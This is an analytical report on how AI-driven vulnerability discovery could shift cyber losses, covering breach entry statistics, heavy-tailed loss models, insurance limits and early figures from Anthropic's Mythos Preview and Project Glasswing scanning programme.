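# How automated vulnerability discovery could change the distribution of cyber losses

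## How a software flaw becomes a financial loss

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of computer programs to find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Security engineers have long done this by feeding a program millions of odd inputs until something breaks. Newer AI systems read the code itself and can also write a working attack. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) recount in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

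Cyber losses are what organisations pay, or fail to earn, when somebody breaks into their computer systems or the systems fail. Estimates of the yearly worldwide total run from around $1 trillion to above $10 trillion, which suggests that nobody can measure it well. Faster discovery of software flaws could raise these losses if attackers find the flaws first, or lower them if software makers do. Whether the change affects ordinary losses or rare, enormous ones depends on how a flaw leads to a loss, and on how losses across many firms add up over a year.

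### From code to cost

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and can remain in the code for decades. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs critical firewalls. Another, in the software library FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

What happens after a flaw is discovered depends on who finds it. A researcher will normally tell the software's maker, who writes a corrected version, called a patch, that users have to install. An attacker will write an exploit, a piece of code or a set of inputs that uses the flaw, for instance to run the attacker's commands on someone else's server. If attackers use the exploit before any patch is available, the flaw is a zero-day. A flaw that is already public, and usually patched, is an n-day, and it remains dangerous to everyone who has not installed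 the patch.

A flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for large companies' business software, went from zero-day to n-day in 2025. According to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, at least four groups of attackers probably exploited it as a zero-day early in the year. Six more exploited it as an n-day after SAP issued a patch in April. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders only left themselves a way back in and looked around. Cleaning up after them cost money, but much more has to happen before an intrusion like that becomes a large loss.

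Mandiant traced attempts to exploit a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite back to July 2025 and found successes from August. In September, a group claiming affiliation with the CL0P extortion brand emailed organisations to say it had stolen their documents. Often one group breaks into a system and another does the damage. Mandiant describes the first group handing over its access, sometimes in under 30 seconds, typically for something more destructive such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays).

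The bill that follows has several parts:

- Interruption: income lost while systems are down, plus the extra expense of working around them.
- Recovery: investigators, notices to customers, and the restoring of data and software.
- Ransom: a payment to unlock systems or to keep stolen data private.
- Liability: lawsuits from customers and partners, legal defence, and regulators' fines.

The ransom is seldom the largest part of the loss from a ransomware attack. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, found that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and that the median payment among those who did was $139,875. Currat and colleagues cite figures from the reinsurer Munich Re in which business interruption made up 51% of costs.

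An hour of downtime costs a factory the same whether the intruder exploited a flaw or used a stolen password, so faster discovery by AI would probably affect the number and timing of intrusions more than the cost of each one. Flaws in systems at the centre of a business are an exception. The flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in SAP, Oracle and Microsoft SharePoint products, which give central access to a company's financial records, operations data or internal documents.

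The economic loss from an incident is its total cost, and the insured loss is the part that insurers pay. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that about 99% of the world's cyber losses are uninsured. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts payouts at close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized policyholders in the US, Canada and the UK. Large companies can buy only limited cover, up to around $750 million by one anecdotal estimate. UnitedHealth Group, the American health insurer, put the cost of the 2024 attack on it at $2.87 billion. A company with $750 million of cover would have borne almost three-quarters of a loss that size itself. Insurance claims are therefore a poor guide to the largest economic losses, because payouts stop at the policy limit.

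### How many breaches begin with an exploited flaw

Many intrusions need no software flaw. An attacker can log in with a password bought on a criminal market, or phone an employee and pretend to be the IT help desk. Verizon's newest data cover October 2024 to November 2025 and include 19,905 breaches, excluding staff error and misuse. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of them, phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%, stolen credentials in 13%, and pretexting (a false story, often told over the phone) in 6%. These figures leave out attacks that only stop machines, because Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. Mandiant found a similar share for flaws in its 2025 investigations, 32%, with voice phishing at 11%, stolen credentials at 9% and email phishing at 6%.

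The figure for flaws was 20% in the previous edition of Verizon's report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon's researchers attributed the rise more to organisations falling behind on patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

This share sets a rough bound on what faster discovery can do by itself. Suppose exploited flaws start a share s of all incidents, and AI multiplies the number of those incidents by k while everything else stays the same. The total then changes by a factor of

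1 + s(k − 1)

With s at 0.31, doubling exploit-led incidents would raise total incidents by 31%. For the total to double, exploit-led incidents would have to more than quadruple. If defenders used AI to remove every exploitable flaw, they would still face 69% of today's breaches.

The bound is loose, partly because some breaches in the other categories may have started with a flaw somewhere else. Mandiant attributes 10% of its cases to a foothold that a different group had already established, and 5% to a compromised third party. If all of those began with a flaw, s would be 0.47. Attackers may also switch from phishing to exploits, which would raise the share of exploits without adding victims. AI that writes better phishing messages could raise losses too, but that effect is separate from vulnerability discovery.

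The ranking differs in other samples. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on public records of incidents, ranks compromised accounts first over the past decade, at 43% to 60% of incidents, though it can assign several techniques to one incident. Palmer (2026), in *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware*, reports that the security firm Sophos found phishing, password-guessing and other attacks on logins overtaking software flaws in ransomware cases. In Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), however, exploited external services rose from 14% of ransomware cases with a known entry point in the second quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third. About a third seems a reasonable working figure for the share of all breaches that begin with a software flaw, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise one.

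The share can swing widely within a single year. In the casework of Cisco Talos, another incident-response team, exploitation of internet-facing applications rose from under 10% of engagements to over 60% in one quarter of 2025. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q3 2025* (2025) attributes the jump largely to ToolShell, a single attack chain against Microsoft SharePoint servers. The figure had fallen to 18% by the first quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). IntelFusions' *Ransomware share of Talos IR cases climbs to 27%* (2026) puts it at 33% in the third quarter, slightly behind phishing at 37%. An annual share that looks steady at about a third can therefore include a quarter in which one set of flaws produces most of a response team's work, and a model of yearly losses has to allow for that.

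### Adding up a year of losses

Actuaries usually start from one line:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

If incidents are independent of one another and their cost does not depend on how many there are, the average annual loss is the average number of incidents a year times the average cost of an incident. For example, an average of ten incidents a year at an average of $2 million each gives an average annual loss of $20 million. Currat and colleagues include this "frequency-severity" model among the methods for pricing cyber policies, but warn that it is likely to underestimate how far risks depend on each other.

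Average losses don't show how bad the worst years can be, so modellers draw an exceedance curve, which gives, for each loss size, the yearly probability of a loss at least that large. The point on the curve where the probability is 0.5% is the 1-in-200 loss, a common measure for setting the capital that insurers must hold. A loss at least that large has the same 0.5% chance every year, and so roughly a 5% chance of happening at least once in any decade, though some people take the name to mean that it comes once every two centuries.

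Cyentia's figures make a small example. The institute puts a typical firm's chance of at least one significant incident in the next year at 9.3%. Among incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a known cost, the median loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million, and 5% of losses were above $32 million. Ignoring years with two or more incidents, three points on the firm's exceedance curve follow:

| Loss in the year | Calculation | Yearly probability |
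|---|---|---|
| Any loss | | 9.3% |
| $603,000 or more | 9.3% × 50% | about 4.7% |
| $32 million or more | 9.3% × 5% | about 0.47% |

The firm's 1-in-200 loss is therefore a little under $32 million. (No real firm is quite this firm. The 95th percentile is $9.1 million for companies with revenue under $100 million and $266 million for those above $10 billion.)

The distribution of losses per incident differs from the yearly exceedance curve, and confusing the two leads to large errors. For this firm, losses exceed $32 million in one incident in 20 but only about one year in 200. The median incident costs $603,000, while the median year costs nothing because nine years in ten have no incident. A group of 1,000 such firms would have about 93 incidents a year, and four or five of them should exceed $32 million in an ordinary year. Even specialists confuse the two distributions. Pain and Romanosky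 describe Cyentia's estimate for 2024 alone, nearly $3 million, as a "median annual loss", when it is the median cost of an incident.

Guidewire's 2025 report on loss curves for the US cyber industry gives one curve for the largest single event in a year and another for the year's total. The two barely differ for one firm, but the total can be far higher for an insurer with thousands of policies, so it helps to check which one a published curve shows.

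### Three ways the curve can move

Faster discovery can change yearly losses by producing more incidents, making incidents larger, or making more of them come from one cause. A simple example separates these effects. It has 1,000 firms, each with Cyentia's 9.3% chance of an incident in a year, and every incident costs exactly $1 million. In the last row, a single shared flaw hits 300 extra firms in one year out of a hundred, and each firm's ordinary risk drops to 9.0% to keep the average the same.

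| Case | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200 yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents | $93 million | about $117 million |
| Twice as many incidents | $186 million | about $218 million |
| Each incident twice as costly | $186 million | about $234 million |
| Same average, with a rare shared flaw | $93 million | about $390 million |

Doubling the number of incidents or their cost raises the average loss and the 1-in-200 loss by roughly similar amounts. The shared flaw does not change the average but more than triples the 1-in-200 loss. Someone who tracked only average losses, or counted incidents over a few quiet years, would see no change.

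The same problem appears inside a single company. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, predict incidents machine by machine, using data from 110,924 machines at 23 organisations. If machines fail independently, their individual probabilities are enough to work out how many will fail together. If they do not, the calculation also requires knowing how the failures are linked. Peters and Eian suggest that newly disclosed flaws and the state of patching may shift those links from week to week, but they leave estimating those changes to future work. Insurers have the same gap on a much larger scale when they estimate accumulation risk, the risk that one event leads to claims on many policies.

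For this reason, the bound from Verizon's 31% applies to the average number of incidents and much less to the last row of the table. A phone call deceives one employee at one firm, while a working exploit can work against every unpatched copy of the same product. Exploited flaws could therefore start a minority of breaches and still cause most of the years in which hundreds of firms suffer losses at once.

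The example understates how severe losses can be because it assumes that every incident costs $1 million. Cyentia's mean loss is more than twenty times its median, so a small number of very expensive incidents account for most of the total. The tail index measures how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases, and it determines whether a single incident can cost more than all the others in a year combined.

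## What past losses show about the largest ones

Estimates of the tail index for cyber losses run from below 0.5 to above 1, and at 1 or below the theoretical average loss is infinite. Much of the disagreement comes from what each research team counted (stolen records or dollars), whose losses it counted, and how it treated a few enormous cases.

### How to measure a tail

The simplest heavy-tailed shape is the Pareto distribution. Above a minimum loss θ, the probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

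P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

where α is the tail index. When α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. When α is 0.7 they are only five times as rare, and when it is 1.5 they are about 32 times as rare.

Solving for x gives x = θ·q^(−1/α), the loss that a fraction q of incidents exceed. The 99th percentile (q = 0.01) is therefore 50^(1/α) times the median (q = 0.5), or about 267 times for α = 0.7 and about 14 times for α = 1.5. If the median incident costs $600,000, one incident in a hundred costs at least $160 million when α is 0.7 and at least $8 million when α is 1.5.

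The main alternative to the Pareto distribution is the lognormal. Losses are lognormal when their logarithms form a bell curve, which tends to happen when many factors multiply together, such as machines affected, hours of downtime and cost per hour. A lognormal tail can look like a Pareto tail over a wide range of sizes, but it eventually thins out faster than any Pareto tail, and a lognormal distribution always has a finite mean.

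Cyentia's figures for 2015 to 2024, a median loss of $603,000 and a 95th percentile of $32 million, are compatible with both shapes. The two curves below pass through those points.

| One incident in | Lognormal | Pareto, α = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $32 million | $32 million |
| 100 | $166 million | $514 million |
| 1,000 | $1.0 billion | $27 billion |
| 10,000 | $4.8 billion | $1.4 trillion |

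The Pareto column cannot be right for the most extreme losses. Cyentia counts about 3,000 publicly reported incidents a quarter, so a 1-in-10,000 incident should occur about once a year, yet no company has ever lost a trillion dollars to a cyber incident. The lognormal curve fits better, though its mean of $11 million is below the $14 million Cyentia observed, which suggests the true tail is somewhat heavier. Because one Pareto curve rarely fits both ordinary and extreme losses, statisticians usually fit it only to the largest ones.

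The most common tool for this is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. The analyst picks a threshold u, takes the k losses above it, and computes

α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

Suppose four losses exceed a $5 million threshold: $6 million, $8 million, $12 million and $40 million. Dividing each loss by the threshold and adding the natural logarithms gives 3.61, so α is about 1.11 and the mean is finite. If the largest loss had been $100 million instead of $40 million, α would be about 0.88 and the mean infinite. Four losses are too few to estimate a tail, but the largest losses also affect estimates from real samples, to a lesser degree.

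The other standard method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold. For an excess y,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. A theorem from the 1970s justifies the method by showing that, for most distributions in common use, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach this distribution. The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be.

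Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, pass on the rule of thumb that analysts should use roughly the top 1% to 5% of losses and look for a range of thresholds over which the estimate stays stable. Setting the threshold too low can make a finite mean look infinite. The lognormal curve in the table has a finite mean, but a Hill estimate of 1 or below implies an infinite one. Applied to a very large sample from that curve, the Hill estimator gives 0.52 from the top half of losses, 0.87 from the top tenth, 0.99 from the top 5% and 1.22 from the top 1%.

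### Counting stolen records

The early studies counted records, because breach-disclosure laws produce record counts and few companies publish their costs. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found that the number of personal identities lost per breach in the 2000s had a power-law tail with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index did not differ between types of organisation, and it stayed the same while the number of lost identities grew steeply up to 2006.

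Maillart and Sornette also offered a reason for the value of the tail index. They found that the largest possible breach grows as organisation size to the power 1.3, and organisation sizes roughly follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1. Raising a Pareto variable to a power divides its tail index by that power, so the predicted index is 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

Two papers from 2016 reached opposite conclusions about the trend. In *Hype and Heavy Tails*, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest fitted Bayesian regression models to a decade of US breaches from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. They found that the full set of breach sizes had a lognormal shape, and they found no increase in either the size or the frequency of breaches. They argued that the heavy tail explained the alarming headlines, because it produces a record-breaking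 breach from time to time even when the underlying risk hasn't changed.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, studied only large breaches from 2000 to 2015. They fitted a Pareto distribution with an upper cut-off and found that the tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, meaning the tail grew heavier. The trend across all breaches can be flat while the trend among the largest worsens, so both papers may be right about the breaches they studied.

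The upper cut-off was too low. Wheatley and his co-authors estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and expected that maximum to grow by half within five years. Later in 2016, Yahoo disclosed one breach of 500 million accounts and another of a billion, and in 2017 it raised the larger figure to three billion.

None of these indices applies directly to financial losses. If a breach's cost grows as the number of records to the power c, the tail index for cost is the index for records divided by c. With a records index of 0.7 and c at 0.5, the cost index would be 1.4, so cost would have a finite mean even though records have an infinite one. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) describes the relationship between records and cost as a matter of continuing debate. Ransomware that halts a factory may cause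 losses without any records being stolen.

### Counting dollars

Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs published the best-known estimate for monetary losses in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019). They took 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses, which are losses from failures of people, processes and systems, and modelled how far losses exceeded a threshold. Chen and Wang put the resulting tail index at 0.6 to 0.7.

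Malavasi and colleagues used a larger source, the Advisen collection of publicly reported events, which covered 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 had both a known loss and the company details the analysis required. Most of the Hill estimates were below 0.5, and the team concluded that cyber losses have an infinite mean almost regardless of industry or type of incident.

One reason to think 0.5 is too low for the losses that matter here is the threshold. When Malavasi and colleagues fitted generalised Pareto distributions, they chose the lowest threshold that a statistical test would not reject, and for most incident types it was close to zero. For phishing, they treated all 179 losses as the tail, the smallest of which was $800. The lognormal calculation above shows how a low threshold can push an estimate towards 0.5.

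The other reason is the mix of incidents. About 37% of the 3,792 losses involve companies contacting people or publicising their details without permission, and the median loss in that group was about $30,000. These losses are mostly legal costs and did not require a break-in.

In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2023), Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues estimated the tail index of the same 3,792 losses with several methods, including some that trim the largest losses because companies may never have paid some of the huge sums reported. The estimates varied widely by method, and the insurance premiums calculated from them ranged from affordable to so expensive that the risk would count as uninsurable.

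Their breakdown by industry shows why trimming has such an effect. The information sector had 668 losses, with a median of $37,740, a mean of $12 million and a maximum of $5 billion. The largest loss makes up about 62% of the sector's total, and without it the mean would fall to under $5 million. It is probably the privacy penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019, which had nothing to do with a software flaw.

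Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied a very different set of victims and got a different result. They analysed more than 200,000 complaints to the French Gendarmerie, the police force for rural and outer-suburban areas, using an algorithm that chooses the threshold automatically, and found a finite mean. Most of the companies in such files are small or medium-sized, and many complainants are private individuals, who cannot lose billions. The result is therefore good evidence about that population but weak evidence about multinational companies.

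The newest study concerns events that can hit many organisations at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $1 billion, with smaller events, or "kittens". A language model extracted the smaller events from insurance claims of 2020 to 2024. The cost of most of them was unknown, so the study estimated their size from the number of victims, scaled against the known catastrophes. The probability of an event at least a given size fell by a factor of five to seven with each tenfold increase in that size, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.70 and 0.85.

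From this they extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in 2020–2024 should occur about every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. The calculation assumes that the largest event of a five-year window happens once in five years and that each tenfold increase in size makes an event about 6.4 times less likely, so two such increases turn five years into roughly 206. The answer depends heavily on the slope. If each tenfold increase made an event five times less likely, the interval would be 125 years, and at seven times it would be 245. The extrapolation also assumes that the same straight line continues for two orders of magnitude beyond the window's largest event.

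Other sources give similar slopes in the upper range. In an earlier study of the 103 largest incidents of 2015 to 2019, the Cyentia Institute found that just over one in four cost more than $100 million and five cost $1 billion or more. The number of incidents therefore falls a bit more than fivefold for a tenfold increase in loss, which gives a tail index of about 0.73. This estimate is based on very few billion-dollar losses, and the 103 incidents were not independent, since the 2017 NotPetya attack alone accounts for nearly a fifth of the total cost.

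Insurance claims suggest a slightly higher index. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 38,181 paid claims in the US from January 2019 to October 2025. The median was about $83,000, the top 10% exceeded $920,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. From the top 10% to the top 2.5%, the probability falls by a factor of 4 and the loss threshold rises by a factor of 5.4, which implies an index of about 0.82.

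Together, these estimates suggest a tail index of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for losses between about $1 million and $1 billion. There are too few cases above $1 billion to estimate it there. Agreement among the estimates does not show that the power law continues for larger losses, because a lognormal curve with Cyentia's parameters also has a local slope in or near the 0.7 to 0.9 range at $30 million, but a much steeper one at $1 billion.

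### Can the average loss be infinite?

In practice, an infinite mean implies that averages from past data never settle, even though companies cannot lose more money than exists. When α is below 1, the sum of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α). At α = 0.7, ten times as many incidents cost about 27 times as much in total, so the average cost per incident rises about 2.7 times just because the sample is larger. An insurer that sets its prices from the average claim of the past decade would charge too little.

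When α is below 1, pooling also makes very large losses more likely. Suppose an insurer swaps one whole risk for 1/n of each of n independent risks of the same kind. For very large x, the pooled loss exceeds x mainly when one of the n losses exceeds n·x. The probability of that is about n × n^(−α), or n^(1−α), times the probability that the original loss exceeds x. With 100 risks and α at 1.5, pooling cuts the chance of a very large loss to a tenth. At α = 0.7, it makes the chance about four times as high.

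*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) builds on a proof that this holds at every loss size. In the paper's model of a market, participants who each carry such a loss refuse to share it with one another. That would undermine ordinary insurance, which pools many policyholders' losses to make them predictable. Participants may still gain by passing their losses to outsiders who carry no such losses and tolerate more risk.

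Every firm has a finite value. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake, and a bankrupt company stops paying its creditors. The tail should therefore bend downwards somewhere, but it is hard to say where. Chen and Wang accept that money is finite, but warn that analysts who cap the distribution or swap in a lighter tail can get answers that depend on which correction they choose. Chen and colleagues add that pooling is still harmful for capped losses if the cap is high enough. The cap on a large company's loss is high. Cyentia found that the top 5% of incidents now cost victims more than a full year's revenue.

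Policy limits are a better reply, because the contract sets the cap. The table gives an insurer's expected payout on a claim known to exceed $1 million, assuming losses above that amount follow a Pareto distribution.

| Policy limit | α = 0.7 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $4.3 million | $2.4 million |
| $100 million | $10.9 million | $2.8 million |
| $1 billion | $24.1 million | $2.9 million |
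| No limit | infinite | $3.0 million |

With any limit, the payout has a finite average and an insurer can price it. At α = 1.5 the limit hardly affects that price, but at α = 0.7 the price more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the limit, so the insurer has to know the tail well to sell large amounts of cover.

Policy limits also don't restrict the number of claims. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), an actuarial study of outages at cloud providers, assumes that individual losses are moderate and that the threat to an insurer's solvency is many customers claiming at once. That assumption seems fair for a portfolio of small policies with low limits, but poor for a portfolio of multinationals.

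A third objection is that the sample may contain too few large losses to rule out a finite mean. For a true Pareto tail, the standard error of the Hill estimate is about α/√k, where α is the tail index and k is the number of largest losses used. The rule of thumb of using the top 1% to 5% would leave 38 to 190 of the 3,792 Advisen losses. If the estimate were 0.9, the 95% interval would run from 0.61 to 1.19 with 38 losses and from 0.77 to 1.03 with 190. Both intervals include values above 1, for which the mean is finite. They also assume independent losses, a correct model and accurate records, so the real uncertainty is larger.

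Data of this kind seem unlikely to settle the question, which may matter less for insurance than the phrase "infinite mean" suggests. Chen and Wang list published tail indices of around 0.7 for some windstorm losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, and insurers cover both, using policy limits and reinsurance. The low estimates do mean that the historical average is not a reliable guide to future costs. Pain and Romanosky still regard some cyber risks as too large or too uncertain in scale to insure, a judgement that does not depend on whether α is 0.9 or 1.1.

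### How typical and extreme losses have changed

Cyentia's 2025 figures show typical losses growing faster than extreme ones. In 2024 dollars, the median loss rose about 15-fold, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, while the 90th percentile rose nearly fivefold, from $6.0 million to $28.5 million. The 90th-percentile loss was 32 times the median in 2008 and about ten times in 2024.

Pain and Romanosky restate the $28.5 million as the average loss among the top tenth of events, but it is the smallest loss in that group. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the average is much higher than the smallest loss. For a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, the average would be three times as high, and for α at 1 or below, it would not be finite.

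Verizon's insurance claims show a different pattern. From 2019 to 2024, the median rose from about $60,000 to $110,000, the threshold for the top 10% from $435,000 to $1.05 million, and the threshold for the top 2.5% from $2.44 million to $5.14 million. All three roughly doubled, while prices rose 23%. The tail index (α) implied by the two upper thresholds barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.87, so the whole distribution shifted upward and kept its shape. This shift still makes very large losses more common. With α around 0.8, doubling every loss raises the probability of exceeding any fixed high amount by about 74%.

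Large companies account for much of the recent growth. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer's average US claim from businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue rose from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small businesses stayed level. One or two huge claims can double a yearly average, so a single year's jump is weak evidence of a trend. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) cites figures from the broker Willis that put the average ransomware loss at $5.3 million and the largest at more than $500 million, more than 90 times the average.

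The International Monetary Fund estimated in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 that the size of extreme cyber losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. UnitedHealth lost more than that from a cyberattack the same year.

The totals combine opposite trends. Cyentia's median ransomware loss rose about 20-fold between 2008 and 2024, to $3.2 million, and the 90th percentile rose from $5.0 million to $27.6 million. Over the same period, the 90th percentile for other system intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. In retail it fell from $147 million to $6.0 million, and Cyentia suspects that card-industry security rules and chip cards limited what thieves could take. Some defensive changes may therefore cut extreme losses by more than 90%.

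### What the records leave out

The typical loss depends heavily on whose records a researcher uses. Verizon's median claim is $83,000 and Cyentia's median for 2015 to 2024 is $603,000, while IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of $4.99 million. An average is always far above the median in data like these, but Cyentia's median is also about seven times Verizon's. Small losses seldom lead to lawsuits or company filings, so few appear in the public records that Cyentia uses. Insurers see many small claims, though Verizon excluded those on which the insurer paid nothing.

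This kind of selection can distort the tail as well as the median. Even in the Advisen data, fewer than 3% of incidents had all the information the researchers needed. If the chance that a loss becomes public is proportional to its size raised to the power r, the tail index in the public record is α − r, where α is the true index. With r at 0.2, a true index of 0.9 would appear as 0.7. Nobody has measured r for cyber losses, but it is very likely positive, because a billion-dollar loss is much harder to conceal than a $2 million one.

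Other gaps make the tail look lighter than it is. Policy limits cut off only about 0.7% of the claims in Verizon's study, but those claims define the tail. Large companies also buy layers of cover from several insurers, and Verizon could not always see the top layer. The top 2.5% of claims from attacks or faults in the software supply chain exceeded $100 million, and Verizon notes that these figures reflect caps on cover rather than the victims' full losses. Cyentia's loss figures are mostly direct costs, so they leave out much of the damage to reputation and future sales.

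Loss data for recent years always look incomplete. About 60% of the 2025 claims in Verizon's data were still open, and lawsuits can add costs years after an incident. Incidents in Cyentia's records appeared to drop at the end of 2024, but the institute found more than 3,500 from that quarter in a separate feed of news reports, enough to fill the gap. Cyentia also found a growing cluster of small losses from accidental disclosures, and thinks newer rules force companies to report minor cases that would once have stayed private.

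### Firm size and the shape of the tail

Large companies lose more, and the gap is widest for the largest losses. In Cyentia's data, the median loss is $357,000 for firms with revenue under $100 million and $2.2 million for those above $10 billion, about six times as much. At the 95th percentile, the larger firms' loss is 29 times as large. Verizon's claims show the same pattern. The threshold for the worst 2.5% is 22 times as high for businesses with revenue above $250 million as for those below $25 million.

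Part of the heavy tail in pooled data therefore comes from mixing small and huge companies, much as Maillart and Sornette argued for stolen records. But losses also vary widely among companies of similar size. The 95th percentile loss is 25 times the median among Cyentia's smallest firms and 121 times the median among its largest.

A tail index depends on the victims as much as on the attacks, which complicates any comparison across time. Cyentia finds that firms with revenue under $100 million make up a growing share of incidents. If that shift continues, the pooled tail will look thinner even if no company becomes safer. A shift back towards large companies would make it look heavier.

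### Why the past tail may not last

Past extortion losses were a poor guide to later ones. The Advisen sample for 2008 to 2020 contains only 110 extortion losses with usable details. Their median was about $10,000 and their mean was $630,000. Cyentia's median ransomware loss for 2024 is five times that mean. The two sources filter their records differently, but an insurer that had priced extortion cover from the earlier sample would have been badly wrong within a few years. Criminals had moved from making small demands to shutting down whole companies, and no one could have predicted that change from the earlier losses.

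Malavasi and colleagues let the tail vary over time in their model, and their results show that such trends are fragile. For malicious breaches, phishing and extortion, both the scale of losses and the tail index rose between 2008 and 2020, meaning that typical losses grew and the tail became thinner relative to them. When they replaced each loss with its rank to remove the influence of extreme cases, time remained significant but most of the other factors did not. They concluded that a few extreme events had driven much of the earlier result.

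Even if the tail index stayed steady, losses could rise, because faster discovery of flaws could increase the number of incidents or the number of companies hit at once.

The records so far provide little evidence about which of these will happen. Verizon's claims data end in October 2025, and Cyentia's incident data and Henderson's claims data end in 2024, so all predate Mythos Preview. In June 2026 figures cited by Insurance Journal, Willis did not yet see AI as a separate cause of cyber claims, but thought it was amplifying existing threats.

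## What AI can now find, and whether the supply of flaws runs out

Loss records lag far behind, so the earliest evidence of what AI is doing comes from tests of AI systems and the bug lists of software projects. This evidence covers finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit, and carrying an attack through a whole network. By late 2026 AI can do all three under test conditions. The effect on losses is still unclear, because attackers can no longer use a flaw that its owner has found and fixed, and the supply of flaws might run down.

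### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could search their own code first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the programme found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and judged the model's rate of false alarms to be lower than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

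The totals have since grown. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from the programme between April and July, and more than 33,000 of the programme's verified finds were rated high or critical. The count comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check any of these numbers, since the partners were mostly searching their own products.

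Open-source software is easier to check because anyone can read its code. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in such software, and the figures on 2 November were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models flagged | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
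| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but they checked only a sixth of all candidates, and Anthropic sends the most serious ones first. The confirmed candidates include any real bug, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it.

Maintainers judge findings more harshly than the reviewing firms do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The volunteers who maintain curl, a file-transfer tool built into many products, received 34 reports from an Anthropic scanner that skips the outside review. They rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to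 assess nine, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sees the curl result as a reason to doubt the 94.2% figure.

The share of a scanner's reports that are correct depends on how many flaws are left to find. If a scan raises ten false alarms in every project, 91% of its reports are correct in a project where it also finds 100 real flaws, but only 23% are correct where it finds three. Researchers have searched curl for decades, so a low share of correct reports there could mean that curl has few flaws left that this scanner can detect.

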